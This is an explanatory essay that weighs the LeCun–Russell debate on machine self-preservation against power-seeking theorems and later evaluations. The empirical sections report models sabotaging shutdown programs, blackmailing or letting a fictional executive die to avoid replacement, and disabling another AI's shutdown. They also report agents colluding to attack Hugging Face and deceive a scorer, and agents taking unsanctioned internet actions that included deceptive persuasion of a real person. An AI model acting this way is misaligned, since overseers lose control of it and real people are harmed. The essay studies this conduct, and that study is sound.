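LeCun thought the discussion was premature because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI. He called it "arguing about the sex of angels", an old European expression for a scholarly dispute that nobody can settle and that has no practical use.

Russell called this "a very weak argument". He argued that any system built on the standard model, whatever its design, would become a problem if developers made it better at achieving its objectives, and that people could see this without knowing how the improvement would come about.

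LeCun answered that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He wrote that plenty of machines could invent new strategies to achieve an objective in games and simple simulations, but that they learned far too inefficiently to be practical in the real world. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2019, but it does not refute Russell, whose claim was about what would happen if the systems improved. By LeCun's own account, the machines in games differed from the ones Russell feared largely in how efficiently they learned, and AI researchers were working hard to increase that efficiency.

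LeCun still had a point about the details. Engineers can't test a safeguard on a machine that nobody knows how to build, and some early work will turn out to address the wrong design. But he did think something useful could be said in advance, and mentioned that he had been recommending a partly trainable objective in talks for several years.

Bengio agreed with LeCun that such machines were not imminent and that much was unknown about what future AI would be good and bad at. In an earlier interview with Will Knight of MIT Technology Review, he had said that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. But he thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues". When Barzov asked whether people knew enough about themselves to build a superintelligent machine that was sure to be friendly, Bengio said no, and added that they had tools that might or might not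 lead to a solution.

His position is consistent, because when to start depends on how long the safety research will take as well as how far away the machines are. If the machines are 30 years away, people can wait 20 years to start research that takes ten, but they are already late if it takes 40.

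## Does the coffee argument hold outside the toy example?

Russell's coffee robot is a single example, so it does not show how often a machine would have reason to protect itself or disable a human. Zador thought killing people would almost never be the best policy, while Russell had told Vanity Fair that a machine with any goal has a reason to stay in existence. Deciding between these claims requires a way to count the goals for which each holds, and nobody in the thread proposed one.

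Alex Turner was still working on his proof when the debate took place. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), posted that December, gives conditions under which most reward functions make it optimal to stay on and keep options open. Turner and his colleagues rewrote much of the paper before NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published it in 2021. A revised version cites the op-ed and Pace's copy of the thread for the idea that fears of power-seeking may come from imagining machines as people. That describes the op-ed well, but the thread also contains Russell's replies to it.

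### How to measure power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense, and a person who is tied up has very little. In an MDP, a reward function *R* can stand for a goal. The power of a state *s* is therefore how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

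Here *V*(*s*, *R*, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Without that factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

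Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A machine that is off stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A machine that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

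An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative does. Such actions can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

### Three final states against one

In one hypothetical case, a machine must either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. It remains in the final state it reaches and maximizes its long-run average reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, ties have zero probability and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a quarter of reward functions and staying on for three quarters. If staying on led to 99 final states, it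 would be optimal for 99 percent.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging which states get which rewards, a set they call its *orbit*, so they do not need to assume random rewards. If the rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18.

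Their main theorem generalises this. Let *S* and *B* be sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, where an outcome records how often the agent visits each state in the long run. *B* contains a copy of *S* if swapping some pairs of states turns *S* into part of *B*. This is the symmetry on which the result depends. For a probability distribution *D* over reward functions, let *P*(*B*) be the probability that some outcome in *B* gives the highest average reward. If the outcomes in *S* and *B* share no states with one another or with the other outcomes that matter, then:

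*P*(*B*) ≥ *P*(*S*) for most *D*

"Most" means that in every orbit, the rearrangements that make *P*(*B*) larger are at least as numerous as those that make it smaller. The proof uses the fact that if a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and another final state makes staying on best. Every reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has at least one counterpart that makes staying on best.

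In many models of a task, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so it offers only one long-run outcome. If the agent could reach at least two other final states instead, the theorem implies that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the usual score with other reward functions. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, he stays in a single "game over" state, while escaping keeps thousands of outcomes open, so escaping is optimal for most reward functions.

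The theorem describes where agents end up rather than the route they take. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The northern state keeps an extra option open, but going there first is a detour for an agent that wants one of the other options. So it isn't true by definition that seeking power is optimal.

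The shutdown result also depends on the agent's patience, because it assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 cares only about the next step, so later options have no value to it. If shutting down and staying on each lead to one next state and the rewards are random, the two choices are equally likely to be optimal. This supports LeCun's preference for machines with short, limited tasks.

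### Designers do not pick objectives at random

Even if most reward functions make a machine avoid shutdown, this matters to a designer only when they might end up with one by accident. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The proof doesn't measure that difficulty, because it counts every rearrangement equally, including some that no reasonable designer would choose.

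In the example with four final states, LeCun could give shutdown the highest reward whenever someone presses the switch. The other 18 rearrangements would then not affect his machine. The theorem is more relevant to someone who does not know what a machine will value, or who tried to specify one reward function and got another.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has found an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They expected their main conclusions to hold for such systems but had not shown it. They also did not know when an agent seeking POWER would take power away from others, though they conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorem is thus closer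 to Russell's claim that the robot would protect its off switch, which it could do with Zador's forcefield, than to his claim that it would disable the human.

Turner's later doubts about treating reward as a machine's goal apply to the theorem too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) mentions them in a footnote. If a trained system need not pursue reward, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals machines might have. To apply the theorem to real systems, one would need to know how training turns reward functions into goals.

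### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition they call *retargetability*. Suppose a decision procedure has adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome in either set *A* or set *B*. The procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if rearranging the settings can switch its choice from *A* to *B*. If each setting that leads to *A* can be rearranged into *n* different settings that lead to *B*, and no two settings that lead to *A* share any of these, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*.

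In the simplest example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best. Here *n* is 2, while in the example with four final states it is 3, which gives three quarters again. This result shows that having more copies of an outcome set guarantees a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper had left open.

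The condition covers a wide range of procedures. A program that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random, and then carries it out competently, also avoids the ghost two thirds of the time. It has no goal and isn't designed to favor survival, but Pac-Man lives in two of the three outcomes. A program that always chooses death is not retargetable, because changing its settings doesn't change its choice.

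Turner and Tadepalli think better learning algorithms will usually be more retargetable. They compare two algorithms on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. An older algorithm, DQN, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so changing the items' values can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore explores better and can find items in other rooms, and changing their values can change where it goes. This flexibility makes an algorithm useful for many tasks, but it also allows many of its possible settings to produce power-seeking.

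This is a serious answer to the suggestion that such behaviour would require a peculiar design. They also infer that reinforcement learning agents in 2022 didn't resist shutdown, and that the cause was an inability to learn such complicated plans rather than the lack of a reason to resist. But their result is still about the proportion of possible settings, whereas developers choose one setting and test the system before they sell it.

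### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) dealt with this more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal. Several goals can fit equally well. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

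Krakovna and Kramar then imagined that a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can choose to shut down and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Suppose shutdown is best under one of the goals that fit its training. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and another state that the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that makes it stay on. The new goal fits the training just as well, since neither state appeared in training. If there are *n* such states to swap with, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has *n* distinct partners that lead it to avoid shutdown. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown, or three quarters when *n* is 3.

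In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, while it can collect another state's reward many times. A patient agent values that repetition more. A state that takes three steps to reach, and where the agent can then stay, is worth 8.1 times its reward to an agent with γ = 0.9 but 0.5 times its reward to one with γ = 0.5. The swap is certain to work only if this multiple is above 1, so *n* grows as the agent becomes more patient.

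This is the best theoretical reply to LeCun's claim that designers choose the objective. Designers choose what to reward in training, but several goals may fit those rewards and differ in ways that matter only in situations that training didn't include. A designer could therefore write a sensible objective and still get a machine that avoids shutdown.

The reply depends on some strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, picked at random from all the goals that fit its training. There is no particular reason to expect a random choice, since training might favour simple goals or ones that resemble what people have written about. The shutdown situation must also be entirely new, so the proof does not cover a machine that developers have trained to accept shutdown in similar circumstances. Finally, rewards cannot be negative, which excludes the machines in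 Leike and colleagues' analysis that do better by switching themselves off.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a route to power-seeking that doesn't involve counting goals. A system with an ambitious goal that its developers did not intend would behave well in training if it expected them to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would strengthen that goal. Once it noticed that training was over, it might seek power more openly. This would explain why training might favour a dangerous goal over a harmless one that fits equally well. But the system must already have such a goal and understand its situation well enough to hide it. These are much larger assumptions than the coffee robot required.

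### From useful to catastrophic

Some philosophers have questioned whether these results support the conclusion that people draw from them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
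- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition moves in a single sentence from the claim that some things are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent can recognise that something is useful and still not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

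Russell could answer that the coffee robot has no other values to stop it, so it would pursue anything useful for fetching coffee. Thorstad's distinction matters for machines with more complicated goals, because Russell must then explain why they would give human welfare too little weight.

The usual explanation is misalignment, but Thorstad thinks the term is too broad. A machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned without endangering anyone. To be catastrophic, a machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad accepts that machines sometimes learn the wrong goals, but notes that the best-known examples involve simple systems playing simple games.

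Thorstad also discusses an example from Russell's book, in which a superintelligent machine is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he called far from the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a machine that understands language need not take a badly worded instruction literally. The refusal is weaker evidence about what such a machine would do after intensive training to cure cancer, since a system can correctly identify an action as wrong and still take it.

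Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorem itself, as Turner and colleagues present it:

Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this would help explain why people could not stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. An agent that wants to save the whales could also avoid shutdown. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict extinction, but it does little to weaken Russell's point that a machine would resist being switched off.

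**The argument depends on how one counts states.** Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland had 12 final states and the outside world still had three, Dreamland would be best for 80 percent of random reward functions (12 out of 15). Either this gives designers an easy way to make machines harmless, or a clever machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but that answer makes the number of states a poor guide to what a machine will do.

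**Most rearrangements are not real possibilities.** Suppose Thorstad can help an old woman cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, some crime would be the best choice in three quarters of the rearrangements, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

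The last of these objections is the most damaging because it applies directly to the figure of three quarters in the shutdown example. It shows that counting alone cannot give the probability that a machine will be dangerous. The Dreamland objection is less decisive because Dreamland must contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, which is easy to arrange in a small grid but much harder for the real world. One could also reply that people build machines to make coffee or money, which exist only outside Dreamland. That is a good reason to expect such machines to stay out, but it relies on what people want from machines rather than on the number of states.

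Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection about rearrangements, because they consider only goals that fit an agent's training. Thorstad's moral education ruled out robbery, and one hopes a machine's training would do the same. But if training leaves some questions open, the dispute is about how many it leaves open and how learning systems settle them.

### Is power always useful?

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reached a more limited conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but doubted that this gives them reason to disempower people. Disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguished preferring to have options from wanting to make them as secure as possible. A machine might avoid giving up an option without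 doing everything in its power to stop others from taking it away.

Gallow also warned against making the thesis true by definition. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, and the claim that agents would want it is uninteresting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes this warning but thinks a version of the thesis can be precise and informative.

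Tarsney considers agents that maximise the expected value of their final outcome, without assuming anything about how they collect reward along the way. He represents ignorance of their goals with a "random agent", which is as likely to favour one outcome as another and is not indifferent between them all. An agent's power depends on which *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Having more power can mean several things, and Tarsney works out how strongly each would attract a random agent choosing between situations A and B:

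| How A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Chooses A more often than B |
| A extends what B offers in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Chooses A at least as often as B |
| A extends such a copy in every direction | Chooses A more often than B |

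Survival fits the top row of the table. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other choices. This supports Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead, without relying on MDPs or built-in drives.

The result assumes that the agent gives up nothing by surviving. Tarsney admits that most real choices involve some trade-off, so an agent will rarely face two options that fit the top two rows exactly. When more power does extend an agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will accept some risk to get it, but only if the risk is small enough. The same limit applies to the coffee robot once Zador adds the possibility of retaliation.

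He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the first situation, where it is certain to get a good result, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither situation gives both agents more power, so we have to know something about their goals to predict their choices.

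Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more reliable when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that power unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. If AI systems instead operate among many competitors, where seeking power is risky and even the strongest cannot control everything, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

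A machine might also have a built-in aversion to seeking power. Tarsney grants that if such aversions are possible, no goal is certain to attract every agent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about a machine's basic preferences, a built-in attraction to power is just as likely, so seeking power might still be the more common choice.

One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so accommodating that any of them could choose the toppings for everyone. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. He thinks agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and will not defer to each other. LeCun wanted machines that would defer, while Russell doubted that a machine with a fixed objective would do so.

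Tarsney avoids claiming that AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to align them. His defence of instrumental convergence therefore barely challenges LeCun's main argument.

### What Russell needed and what LeCun denied

Russell's coffee robot was enough to refute the op-ed. The theorems also show that objectives that give a machine reason to protect itself are common under several reasonable ways of counting, so it is hard to dismiss the robot as a rare exception.

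LeCun denied that machines built by competent people would pursue power strongly enough to cause a catastrophe. He did not really deny Goal Realization, but he did deny Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and to a large extent Goal Pursuit, for the machines people are likely to build. Russell therefore needed a claim about those machines, not about most mathematically possible objectives. His best evidence in the thread was that companies already used badly chosen objectives, which no theorem about rearranged rewards can confirm.

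A better theorem could help by replacing the random choice in Krakovna and Kramar's model with a realistic account of which goals training favours. If training reliably favoured goals that let people switch a machine off, even in unfamiliar situations, LeCun would have good grounds for his confidence. If training had no such tendency, or favoured goals that reward staying on, sensible objectives would not be enough.

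An experiment could test the same thing. Researchers could train many copies of a capable system on a useful task with the safeguards that LeCun recommended, varying the details of training. They could then put the copies in shutdown situations not seen in training, and vary how much resisting would help with the task and how risky it would be. If the copies' goals were random and there were three suitable alternatives to shutdown, at least 75 percent would resist when resisting had no downside. The results would favour LeCun if almost no copies resisted, even as the systems became more capable. A substantial share resisting would favour Russell, especially if that share grew with capability or persisted when resisting was risky. The researchers would also have to make sure that the systems could not detect the test, since a system that would resist a real shutdown might accept one it could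 identify as fake.

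## Have AI systems shown self-preservation or power-seeking?

The tests run so far are simpler than this. Most use finished commercial models and vary only the instructions. They show that some AI systems will prevent their own shutdown without being asked to, but this behavior can have several causes, not all of which support Russell's argument.

### Palisade Research and the shutdown program

In July 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. A *reasoning model* is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Palisade gave several language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. The model could let this happen, or tamper with the shutdown program and finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the program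 in 79 of the first 100 runs.

Nobody had told the models in those runs to accept a shutdown, so Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three of OpenAI's reasoning models still sabotaged the program in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed the new instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, even without it. All these models had the same task and the same reason to keep running, so having a goal that shutdown would block evidently doesn't make every system resist.

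Some commenters objected that the instructions contradicted each other, since a model that shut down could not finish the maths. Palisade therefore told the models to accept shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of runs. Palisade also moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. OpenAI trains its models to put these above a user's requests, yet sabotage became more common, and Palisade could not explain why.

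When Palisade asked the models what they had done, they often wrote that they had disabled the program to finish the task. But one wrote that it had followed the developer's instructions to override the shutdown, when its instructions were to allow it. Such explanations are therefore weak evidence of why the models disabled the program.

Palisade also looked for signs of a survival motive. Changing "yourself" to "the machine" in the instruction reduced o3's resistance to shutdown but not that of the other models. Warning that the computer held the model's only copy, and that it would "never run again", increased resistance in every model tested. This could reflect a wish to survive or imitation of human writing. Palisade compared a model imitating human writing to an actor in an improvised scene, and thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

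In 2026 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger version of the test with thirteen models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of runs. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter wording. The two accounts presumably describe different versions of the test, perhaps with the instruction in different places.

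Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. Resisting shutdown in this test did no significant harm, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and he considers the other twelve models' results largely evidence against widespread resistance. His conclusion about catastrophic risk is reasonable, but Russell's claim about the off switch was more modest. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish some arithmetic is quite similar to the coffee robot in Russell's example.

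### Google DeepMind's simpler explanation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that the models simply did not know which instruction to put first. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and built their own version of the test. Each time the model asked for a maths problem, it received one, and on the third occasion it also learned that its next request would shut it down. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions and counted it as complying only if it made that request immediately:

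| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to accept shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's count of successful sabotage, because the other 93 percent includes runs in which the model only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Some of the remaining failures were misunderstandings. Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

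OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The threat of deletion made no difference once the instructions were clear, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive.

The last row of the table closely matches LeCun's remark that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. It matches Russell's example equally well. But it is evidence against a survival instinct, which would operate whether or not the model had finished its maths.

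Gemini's written reasoning suggested another explanation. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply without any advance instruction, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the advance instruction, it failed less often, but 89 percent of those failures included this reasoning. In the comments under the study, one author compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. A player may well assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

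Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test could reveal little about self-preservation, and that it pointed more to accidents caused by unclear instructions than to models with their own agenda. In their version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than their own, which probably explains part of the disagreement. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even zero failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which could mean many failures in a system used millions of times a day. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, also concluded that an apparent alignment failure can have a mundane cause.

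A reader of the study objected that the models had recognized that avoiding shutdown was useful but had given more weight to explicit instructions. A co-author responded by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The co-author thought the narrow kind, together with a habit of following instructions, explained everything in the experiment. The reader said the narrow kind was worrying enough, because the same reasoning would reappear with each new goal.

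Russell's coffee robot is an example of the narrow kind. He never claimed that a machine would have a wish to live that persisted from one task to the next, so evidence against such a wish does not refute his argument. The study does support LeCun's view that the behaviour is easy to prevent, at least in a simple test, since one carefully worded message was enough to prevent it.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

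In *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic had models work for fictional companies, with harmless business goals and access to email and confidential information. The models then either faced replacement by a newer model or found that the company's plans conflicted with their goal. In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that the person who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic tested 16 models. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when there was no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals, often despite direct orders not to.

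In a more extreme scenario, a model could avoid replacement by letting a fictional executive called Kyle die. According to a commentary by the organisation LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 let him die in 94 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that always accepted its replacement.

The coffee argument explains blackmail when replacement would stop a model from reaching its goal. It is a weaker explanation for the results of a variant that a reader quoted in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda. In that variant, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement shared their priorities, yet most blackmailed the executive. A robot that cares only about coffee should have no reason to resist replacement by an equally good robot. Some models reasoned that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, or that losing a useful system must be bad for the company.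 Others wrote that self-preservation was "critical" without giving a further reason. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

A hint in the instructions may partly explain the behavior. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line in the system prompt, apparently one about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. The model might have been trying to follow its instructions as it interpreted them. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* likewise applies the DeepMind explanation to the blackmail. Mowshowitz also points out that people write careless prompts in real life, so this kind of explanation is only partly reassuring.

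The models might also have been acting out the plot of a thriller. As Palisade notes, Anthropic found more self-preservation when the models wrote that they believed the situation was real. This is evidence against simple play-acting, but it is not conclusive, because a character in a thriller would also write as if the danger were real.

### Newer models and the protection of other AI

Tests on later models gave mixed results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research at Google DeepMind in which scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The researchers also found that businesses almost never used such language in real prompts. This supports LeCun's position, because the behaviour seems to require that language.

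Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, including Dawn Song, studied whether models would protect one another. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI with which it had a history of good relations. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task, so the DeepMind explanation does not apply directly. The models may have taken the friendly history as a hint about what to do, or imitated the loyalty people show to colleagues.

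In Russell's example, a machine has no reason to protect another machine unless doing so helps with its own task. Nobody in the 2019 thread discussed whether machines might side with each other. That possibility matters for LeCun's last safeguard, a specialised AI that would stop a dangerous one, because the safeguard works only if the defender would act against its target.

### The Hugging Face incident

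The largest episode so far began on 7 July 2026 with an ordinary test of ability. OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a collection of security challenges in which an AI agent has to break into practice software through a specified flaw. An *agent* here is a language model that uses tools and works through a long task on its own. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages. From 11 to 13 July, a large group of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

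METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

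Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the challenges. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found another way to get the right answers, which it calls a universal cheat. But their instructions said that other approaches would fail, and the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

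According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found a somewhat different motive. Of these, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main reason. For about 30, the main reason was finding solutions or other agents' work. These numbers are rough because METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material.

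The agents did seek power, in the sense of the ability to achieve many different goals. Of the 100, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and some wrote about building general capabilities for the group. Although they had many different tasks, they converged on the same intermediate aims, much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. However, the agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks and a common obstacle, so this is much weaker evidence of convergence than the same behaviour in unrelated systems would be.

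The agents did not consistently try to preserve themselves. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs but give the others useful information. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with Russell's argument, because an agent that expects no more reward has no reason to preserve itself. If the agents had a built-in survival drive, such volunteers would have been rare.

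Unlike the coffee robot in Russell's example, many agents helped others by sharing discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. METR saw no sign of agents exploiting others' work without contributing anything general themselves. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

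The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person. Most carried on regardless, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The agents evidently had some representation of what people would object to, but it seldom changed what they did.

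### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

Later that month the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

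| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind, so the actions were not independent. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

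In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and used them to try to persuade a real person to accept harmful code into a public software project. The person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

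AISI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the challenge, not resisting shutdown. They did not try to break out of the isolated computers on which they ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told them to leave real people alone. It could not establish when the agents understood that the people were real.

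### Which causes fit the evidence?

The clearest support for Russell comes from what systems did to complete an assigned task. Pursuit of the task explains the British incident, much of the attack on Hugging Face, and why a model stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished its maths. None of these systems needed an instinct for survival or dominance, which was Russell's point. LeCun and Zador were right that intelligence had not brought such an instinct with it, but wrong to infer that a system without one would have no reason to seek control.

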